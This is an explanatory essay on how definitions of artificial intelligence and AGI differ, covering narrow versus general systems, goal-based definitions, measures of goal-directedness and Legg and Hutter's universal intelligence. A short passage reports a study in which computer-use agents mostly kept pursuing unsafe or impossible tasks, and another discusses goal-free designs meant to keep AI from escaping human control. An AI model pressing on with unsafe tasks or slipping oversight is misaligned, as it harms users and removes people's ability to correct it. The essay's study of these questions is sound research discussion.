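# How definitions of artificial intelligence differ: goals, breadth, thresholds and lists of human abilities

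## What is narrow intelligence, and what does a qualifier add?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of it, according to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Writers on advanced AI therefore tend to add a condition, or qualifier, to the word "intelligence". They may require a system to pursue goals, cope with many environments, match a human being, or show certain listed abilities. The choice of qualifier determines which machines meet the definition.

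A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any mathematician, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Few people would call either machine intelligent without adding "at sums" or "at chess", because the calculator cannot play chess and Deep Blue's program cannot add up a restaurant bill. Narrow AI is the usual name for a system that is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, however good it is at them. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving as examples, and acknowledge that some programs do these tasks extremely well.

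Narrow systems do well partly because of the kind of problem their builders choose. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls a problem "well-structured" if it has a known starting state, a known goal, a fixed set of moves between them and a definite test for a solution. Chess has all of these. The board shows the whole state of the game, the rules fix every legal move, and the weight of the pieces doesn't matter. Programmers could therefore reduce playing chess to searching a tree of moves and countermoves, a much simpler problem for which they already had methods. The same search can't help a doctor or a town planner until someone has turned their problem into states and moves.

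### Performance and breadth

Performance is how well a system does on a given task. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which it does adequately. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats performance and breadth as independent. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. Goertzel had made the same distinction years earlier, in a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

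If machines differ in both performance and breadth, we can't say which is more intelligent until we decide how to combine the two. Suppose there are ten tasks, each marked out of 100. A specialist scores 100 on one task and zero on the other nine, while a generalist scores 15 on every task. The specialist has the higher best score, 100 to 15, but the generalist has the higher average, 15 to 10. If we count the tasks each machine passes, the specialist wins one to zero with a pass mark of 50, and the generalist wins ten to one with a pass mark of 10. Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence adds up performance over a vast range of environments, and it gives Deep Blue a low score. A 2023 scheme from Google DeepMind keeps the two dimensions separate, in a grid.

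Breadth is the harder of the two to measure, since it depends on what counts as one task. A language model is trained on a single task, predicting the next word, and by that count it is as narrow as a chess engine. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, thinks this task is special because a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict text well, and users can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. The model is broad if we count its uses instead. For most purposes that is the better count, because it covers what the machine can do to help or harm people.

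Some psychologists reject the word "general". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Gopnik thinks different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. The builders of AGI concede much of this. Pennachin and Goertzel call human intelligence "not all that general", and note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. Goertzel expects every real system to have limits, but maintains that some are more general than others. That seems enough to justify using "general" as a comparative, but anyone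 who uses it as a pass-or-fail condition still has to say how much breadth is enough.

### Strong, weak, general, narrow

The founders of the field saw no need for the word "general". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a study of the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", including language, abstraction and self-improvement. Three years later, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". According to Roitblat, who quotes the prediction, most researchers had abandoned this breadth for specific problems by the end of the 1960s, and then turned to those with economic value, such as finding cancer in X-ray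 images.

The terms "strong" and "weak" AI came from philosophy and originally had nothing to do with breadth. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. Searle did not object to the weak view but argued against the strong one with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a set of rules in English, matches Chinese symbols by their shapes alone, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the person lacks, so it understands nothing either.

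Searle's main target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Told that a man had stormed out of a restaurant when his hamburger arrived burnt, it could infer that he had not eaten it. The program was very narrow, yet supporters of strong AI held that it understood the stories. Conversely, a machine that did every human job without understanding anything would be extremely general but would still not be a mind in Searle's sense.

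Later writers mixed the terms "strong" and "weak" with "general" and "narrow". The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call artificial general intelligence, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel objected because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which needlessly insults the people who built Deep Blue, "a rather strong chess player", and because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has a clause headed "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI". It is clearer to use "strong" and "weak" for whether a machine has a mind, and "general" and "narrow" for breadth.

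### Where the term AGI came from

Two people coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. The first was Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who studied arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) used the term for systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Such systems need not be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

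The term came into circulation by another route, through a book on ambitious approaches to AI that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that this title was too provocative, "since after all, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". Legg suggested AGI in response to a round of emails to friends, and the editors adopted it because they had nothing better. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 and 2007. The paper also quotes the book's definition, in which an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can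 learn to deal with problems it didn't know about when it was built.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a protest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought the field had narrowed, around the time of Deep Blue, to training computers for single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, considered the term pejorative. She thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although many of the narrow projects later contributed to progress in machine intelligence.

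### The AI effect

People have tended to stop counting a narrow success as intelligence soon after someone achieves it. Observers call this the AI effect, and a well-known quip defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the standard example. According to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. When Deep Blue won, critics attributed the win to brute force. People likewise came to see speech recognition and the reading of printed text, once central problems of AI, as ordinary engineering.

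There is a good reason to stop treating chess as a mark of general intelligence, although some people see the change as moving the goalposts to keep something special for humans. People had valued chess as a sign of other abilities. A child who plays excellent chess can probably also follow an argument and learn algebra, so the game is some evidence of wider ability in children, but the same inference fails for machines. Roitblat identifies the fallacy: even if a general intelligence would pass a test, a machine that passes it is not necessarily general, because a method that works only for that test would pass too. Deep Blue's victory proved its skill at chess but did not show that it could do anything else.

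This defence has a limit, because if critics may withdraw every test after a machine has passed it, no result could ever count in a machine's favour. The obvious remedy is to fix the tasks and the pass mark beforehand. That would restrain enthusiasts as well as sceptics. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart, but the leading AI companies have lately been trying to collapse it.

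### Four questions for any definition

To agree on terms beforehand, one has to know what a definition leaves open. One can find most of the gaps by asking which tasks the system must perform, how well, compared with whom, and on whose initiative. The last question is about autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human direction. Making a calculator faster or more accurate would not make it more autonomous, because it would still do nothing until someone pressed a key.

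The two early definitions of AGI give quite different answers.

| | Gubrud | Goertzel and Pennachin's book |
|---|---|---|
| On what tasks? | Industrial and military work that needs a human mind | Complex problems in various contexts, some of them new to the system |
| How well? | Well enough to replace the person | No level stated |
| Compared with whom? | The human brain, and whoever now does the job | Nobody |
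| On whose initiative? | That of the people who own or command it | Its own |

Neither Gubrud's definition nor the book's is simply stricter than the other, so they shouldn't be ranked on one scale from easy to hard. A machine might run a mine, fly a transport plane and draw up a battle plan as well as professionals do, acquiring whatever knowledge these jobs require, but act only on orders and have no understanding of itself. It would satisfy Gubrud's definition but not the book's. A household robot might manage its own day, have a fair idea of its own limits and keep learning unfamiliar chores, but be slower and clumsier than any adult at all of them. It would have a good claim under the book's definition but none under Gubrud's.

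The questions also reveal problems in the definitions. Gubrud's comparison with the brain's "complexity and speed" concerns the machinery rather than the work it does. Read literally, it would exclude a simple, slow program that did every job on the list. Burnell and colleagues quote a version of Gubrud's sentence that lacks the words "industrial or military", which turns a definition about factories and armies into one about work of any kind. In the book's definition, "a variety" could mean five contexts or five thousand.

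### What a definition is for

Whether it is a fault for a definition to leave a question open depends on what the definition is for. Gubrud was worried about how fast countries could rearm. Human workers and soldiers slow an arms race because they get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and resist "being herded into senseless wars". He feared a war machine without these limits that would obey at once, so his argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or takes initiative.

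Goertzel needed a name for a research aim. He told Muehlhauser that its purpose was partly to attract money and collaborators for his own projects and partly to encourage such work in general. At a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, he found that many AI researchers had been pursuing general intelligence quietly because they feared for their reputations. He kept the conferences that followed neutral between technical approaches. A definition with an exact threshold would not have helped bring these researchers together and might have started quarrels among them. A vague definition caused little trouble because no one was yet close enough to the goal to dispute whether they had reached it.

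Measuring progress towards AGI requires a more precise definition, with parts that can each be scored. Burnell and colleagues complain that people use "AGI" as shorthand for various kinds of capable system, so nobody can tell how far off it is. They propose breaking general intelligence down into separate abilities, testing systems and people on the same tasks, and comparing the scores.

Forecasts of AGI need an event that two people who disagree about AI would both recognise when it happened. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on even the year it arrived. Researchers can work towards a goal without agreeing on when it has been reached, but a forecast of even odds of AGI by 2030 predicts nothing definite until the four questions have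 answers. Two forecasters who give different dates may disagree only about what counts as AGI.

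## What changes when intelligence means achieving goals?

Many AI researchers define intelligence in terms of achieving goals. John McCarthy, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Goertzel's version is "achieving complex goals in complex environments". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists both among its eighteen definitions by AI researchers. The word "goal" occurs in nine of those eighteen, but in only two of the thirty-five from psychologists, who more often mention learning, reasoning or adapting to new situations.

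Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimising here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Yudkowsky measures it in bits, the number of times one must halve the set of possible outcomes to get down to the fraction that are at least as good as the one the system reached. Suppose a room's temperature could equally well settle anywhere in a 32-degree range, and a thermostat holds it in the one-degree band that the owner wants. That band is one thirty-second of the range, which takes five halvings, or five bits of optimisation. The other two words in the definition limit how much intelligence such devices have under it. "Efficient" takes into account the time, energy and computing used, and "cross-domain" adds breadth, which the thermostat lacks.

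In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He criticises the field built on this definition because it doesn't require the objectives to be good for anyone, so a machine with a badly chosen objective does more damage the more intelligent it is. Russell would prefer machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives.

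The word "expect" matters because an agent can also achieve its goals by luck. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for a "Yes" and loses it for a "No", so after a few rounds any sensible player always says "Yes". In the thirteenth round, without warning, the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer.

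In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind conjectured that maximising a reward, a number that signals how well a system is doing, could by itself produce perception, memory, language and general intelligence in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that aims only to get food, for example, still has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and allow for the winter. The conjecture is about where abilities come from, not how to define intelligence, and is only that reward is sufficient. Large language models acquired most of their command of language by predicting text, before anyone rewarded them for good answers, so reward does not seem to be necessary. If every correct prediction counts as a reward, it is hard to see what could refute the conjecture.

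### Why a definition might need a goal

Legg and Hutter summarize their collection of definitions by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts. They concede that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having an objective, or might have no desire to use its intelligence. But they say that intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". For example, if a machine could prove any theorem but never produced any output, an observer could not distinguish it from a machine that could prove none.

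The argument shows that a test of intelligence needs a goal, but not that the goal must belong to the thing being tested. A program that answers whatever people type into it displays its ability even if the goals are entirely theirs.

In Legg and Hutter's method, the tester chooses the agent's goal. If builders fixed a goal inside each agent, every agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude most machines, and even dogs and cats understand little of an explanation. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The agent's fixed goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment's designer decides what earns reward, so the task can be anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

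Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses whether the toss will give zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" wins half the time and the other guesses each win a quarter of the time, so "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round and the others 25. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%. A good player will switch to "two" after watching the coins for a while, without anyone having to explain the game or announce the change.

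A goal also needs a time limit. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 at every step, while another explores for eighty steps at an average of 0.2 and gets 1.0 at every step after that. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward that any environment can give at 1, and how each environment spreads that total over time determines how much speed matters. A low score is still hard to interpret, a difficulty they take from research on animals. It may mean that the agent can't do the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

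### What drops out

Under a goal-based definition, a machine's intelligence depends on the results it gets, not how it gets them. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, and allow that capacities humans don't have might produce it too. A machine therefore doesn't have to resemble a person or understand anything to count as intelligent. The person in Searle's locked room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language, would score as well as a native speaker.

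In Legg and Hutter's view, knowledge counts toward intelligence only when an agent can use it for some purpose. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person has. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would be intelligent under that definition.

Physical strength and money also help people achieve goals, but McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" excludes them from intelligence. Legg and Hutter get the same effect by giving every agent in an environment the same set of possible actions, so that only the choice of actions can affect how well an agent does. Russell's sentence has no such restriction and, read literally, would imply that people become more intelligent when they inherit money.

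### A thermostat, a chess engine and a chatbot

A thermostat senses the temperature, acts on it and usually achieves its goal. By McCarthy's definition, it has a little intelligence. McCarthy was comfortable with such conclusions, and argued in 1979 that one can ascribe beliefs even to thermostats. Goertzel's definition excludes thermostats because it includes the word "complex". Legg and Hutter's measure would give a thermostat a very low score, because it succeeds in very few environments.

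A chess engine has a harder goal and is far better at reaching it, but it lacks breadth. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers reprogrammed it.

The hardest case is a language model that only answers questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a model that has only learned to match the statistics of human text has no such preference. Developers usually then train the model with rewards for answers that people like, which Bengio and colleagues think does give it goals. Even without that training, a model that otherwise completes text without any goal can serve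 a user's goal if the user writes that goal into the prompt, treats the output as what a person with that goal would do next, and acts on it.

### When is it right to ascribe a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a practical test for whether a thing has beliefs and goals, which he developed most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what its designer built it to do. We can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. In his view, a thing has beliefs and goals if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

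Attributing a goal to a thermostat adds almost nothing, since "on below 20 degrees, off above" already covers all it does. Attributing one to a chess engine adds a great deal. No opponent can trace the millions of positions the engine examines, but anyone can predict, by assuming that it aims to win, that it won't give away its queen for nothing. A chatbot falls in between, because the assumption that it aims to be helpful predicts many of its answers but fails badly for others.

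Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer. A being that knew the position of every atom could predict people without ascribing any goals to them. Dennett replied that such a being would miss a real pattern. Someone who intends to buy shares may telephone a broker, write a letter or walk into an office. These actions involve quite different movements of atoms, and the being could not see what they have in common without recognizing the intention.

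Dennett's test has inspired a formal one. In 2024, MacDermott and others proposed measuring goal-directedness by how well an assumed set of preferences predicts a system's behaviour, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). But when a system never reaches a goal, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is incapable of reaching the goal or isn't pursuing it.

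### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it by comparing three average results on the same task:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

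A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, so a weak model can also score 1.

The researchers tested the models on simulated toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high, using three, four or five blocks at a time. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In another, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build those towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these challenges.

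Everitt and colleagues tested what a model could do by giving it the parts of each task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then fed its typical errors into 10,000 simulated runs of the whole task to calculate the result it would have achieved with the same care throughout. Suppose that picking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model's calculated result is 17, and its actual result is 16. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

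Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task thirty times with each number of blocks. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks with measuring was too small to be certain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the task that combined planning and building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

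The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model, but it is less clear what. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that skimps on measurements may be pursuing another goal. All eight models date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores are more out of date than the method.

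A model can also keep pursuing a goal it can't reach. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes tests of agents that operate a computer, in situations where a sensible assistant would stop because the task was unsafe or impossible. On average, the models showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 84.4% but completed the undesired action in only 21.1%, so it looked safe only because it lacked the ability to finish.

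Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it found its way to a target square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Its moves were worse on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. They could also decode a rough map from the network's internal activity, showing the positions of the model and the target. Such a map is better evidence of a goal than success alone, since a machine could succeed out of habit, but the detours show that this model pursued its goal only loosely.

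Some failures don't come from pursuing any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has a lot of bias, while one that acts incoherently has a lot of variance. Making models larger had different effects in different experiments, and the researchers concluded that size alone probably won't remove the incoherence.

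### Intelligence without goals

If capability and goal-directedness vary separately in existing models, one might build a very capable machine with very little goal-directedness. Eric Drexler proposed something like this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general capability to come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do anything people wanted. Each service would optimise something, but no single agent would need long-term plans for the world.

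Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would go further and remove goals from the most intelligent component. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A fully paralysed person may be very intelligent and have many goals but no affordances. They think a machine needs all three to escape human control, and propose a "Scientist AI" without goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Every question has one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so the machine cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world.

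Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out how to train such a predictor. Ordinary language models learn to imitate people and may pick up human drives. The new design would record that a certain author wrote a sentence and infer separately whether the sentence is true. The predictor would then have to explain people's goals but would have no reason to copy them. The trainers would also never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that the limit is low because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and nothing in the training favours that pattern.

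A machine like this, which might know more science than anyone alive and yet pursue nothing, is awkward for goal-based definitions. If accurate prediction counts as its goal, then every trained system has a goal, and requiring one excludes nothing. The 2025 paper *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* also takes a scientist as its model, but its definition would exclude this machine. It defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, and lists autonomy, agency and motives among the requirements.

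The case for motives rests on long projects. Someone who runs a year of experiments has to decide what to try next, find missing information, recover from failures and remember the purpose of the work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes how AI agents go wrong on such work: they adopt the wrong intermediate target, overlook information, let a local obstacle displace the main goal, or skip the final check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) nonetheless reports, from data collected by the evaluator METR, that agents independently complete longer and longer tasks. If customers want such work, a machine that only answers questions may lose out to one that acts.

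Bengio and colleagues answer that the part of a system that acts can be separate from the part that holds the knowledge. A program that people can read and audit could run searches and experiments, while the predictor only estimated what would follow from each step. This seems right as far as it goes. Something has to keep track of the aim of a year's work, but it could be a person or a few pages of code. The whole system still has a goal, though, and the 2026 paper leaves the design of a complete agent for later. A goal-based definition will count the predictor and its program together as intelligent, but doesn't clearly settle whether the predictor alone is. Likewise, it will count Drexler's services together with the people who direct them, but doesn't clearly settle whether the services alone are intelligent.

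### Goals and autonomy

Having a goal is different from working without supervision. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) breaks AGI down into autonomy, generality and intelligence (here, competence at cognitive tasks), and counts a system as full AGI only if it matches or exceeds the best humans in all three. A system can have any one without the others. Aguirre gives examples of systems that are capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

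This scheme does not list goals separately, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) distinguishes them from autonomy. It describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A thermostat can run for twenty years without attention, which makes it very autonomous, but its goal is trivial and someone else set it. A chess engine plays only to win, but it makes no move until somebody starts a game. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "highly autonomous systems", so it requires autonomy, which Legg and Hutter's definition does not.

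Who chose the goal also matters. Legg and Hutter's agents pursue whatever earns reward, and Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard models worked at goals the researchers gave them. A model might score 1 on every block task in that study without ever starting anything on its own. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, the agent must direct itself.

The distinction affects what people would allow companies to build. Aguirre wants to prevent the combination of high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, but would permit powerful tools that remain under human control. Bengio wants to remove the goals. A brilliant research system might pursue a cure for malaria but wait for a person to approve every experiment. It would lack the autonomy that Aguirre's full AGI requires, but it would still have the trait that Bengio wants to leave out, because it would prefer a world with the cure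 to one without.

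## What does "in a wide range of environments" add?

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", so their definition requires breadth as well as a goal. It leaves open which environments belong to the range and how much each should count. They answer both questions with a formula they call universal intelligence, which they want to apply to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm.

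### Building the measure

In the formula, an agent sends actions to its environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The history is everything they have sent so far. The agent, π, is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after each possible history. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in the same way.

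Both the agent and the environment can behave randomly, so an agent may receive more reward on one run than on another. Its score in an environment, V, is therefore its expected total reward, which is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, weighted by their probabilities. Because an environment's total reward is capped at 1, V is between 0 and 1.

The range contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with random events if a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter considered also admitting environments whose probabilities no program can calculate. Most of these have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and they contain little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction to computable environments may exclude nothing real, because physicists know of no law that a computer could not simulate in principle.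 Even quantum mechanics is computable, though simulating it can be extremely slow.

Because the range is infinite, the environments can't all have the same positive weight, however small, or the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the series, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as right and 58 as wrong, so test designers already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

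Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A string of a trillion random digits almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The length also depends on the computer that runs the program, called the reference machine.

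An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for every bit. An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum of its weighted scores over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ can never exceed 1 either.

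Complexity in this formula is different from difficulty. An environment might have very intricate rules but give the full reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. Legg and Hutter still give that environment a low weight. An agent that uses Occam's razor has to guess how its environment works before it knows which parts affect the reward, so the complexity of the whole environment counts.

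### Why a simple learner outranks Deep Blue

Legg and Hutter could not calculate Υ for real agents, but they ranked some simple ones by reasoning about the formula. Of these, they ranked an agent that acts at random lowest, and only an agent that was trying to fail would do worse. The random agent gets some reward in environments that give reward whatever it does, but it can't exploit any pattern, however obvious.

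Deep Blue also has a very low Υ. Its V is very high in the chess environment, but the rules of chess take many bits to specify, so that environment has a small weight. Deep Blue does badly in all other environments because it can only play chess.

A very basic learner ranks above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did next and what reward followed. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. If it has two buttons and only the left one gives a reward, it will soon press the left one 95% of the time, 90% by choice and half of the remaining 10% by chance. Deep Blue cannot learn which button gives the reward. A great many environments contain a regularity this simple, and the simplest environments have the largest weights, so the learner's modest gains in all of them outweigh Deep Blue's near-perfection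 at chess.

More capable learners rank higher still. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner can't discover this, because its table has no column for its previous action, but a learner with a longer memory can. Both fail on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, while one that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb.

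AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised earlier and from which the measure derives, has the highest possible Υ by construction. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K). As observations come in, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them. It then works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, since it depends on K, which no program can calculate.

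Legg and Hutter don't say where people would come in this ranking. A person would spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the senses. They raise the possibility that people would score no higher than some learning algorithms.

### A worked example

An example with three imaginary environments, two simple games and a more elaborate board game, shows how much the weights matter. A specialist plays the board game perfectly and can do nothing else, while a generalist is mediocre at the simple games and hopeless at the board game.

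| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple game B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Board game | 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.00000095** | **0.075** |
| **Plain average** | | | **0.33** | **0.30** |

The generalist's weighted total is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.03125 = 0.075, nearly 80,000 times the specialist's. If the three environments counted equally, the specialist would score higher, with 0.33 to the generalist's 0.30.

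Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary text. Any real piece of human work, such as keeping a company's accounts, would need a far longer program and so have almost no weight. An agent therefore can't get a high Υ by mastering a list of such tasks, and needs a method that works in unfamiliar surroundings. A good accountant and a bad one would have almost the same Υ if they differed in nothing else.

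### The choice of reference machine

The complexities in the table are for one particular reference machine. A second machine could have the board game built in. It runs the board game if the first bit of a program is 1, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as the first machine would. The complexity of the board game falls from 20 bits to 1, and those of the simple games rise from 3 and 5 bits to 4 and 6. The specialist now scores 0.5, while the generalist scores 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.015625, or about 0.04. The ranking has reversed, although neither agent has changed and both machines can run the same environments.

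For many uses of K, the choice of machine matters little. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But because the weights are powers of two, those bits can change a weight by an enormous factor. Cutting 19 bits from the board game's complexity multiplied its weight by 524,288. Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

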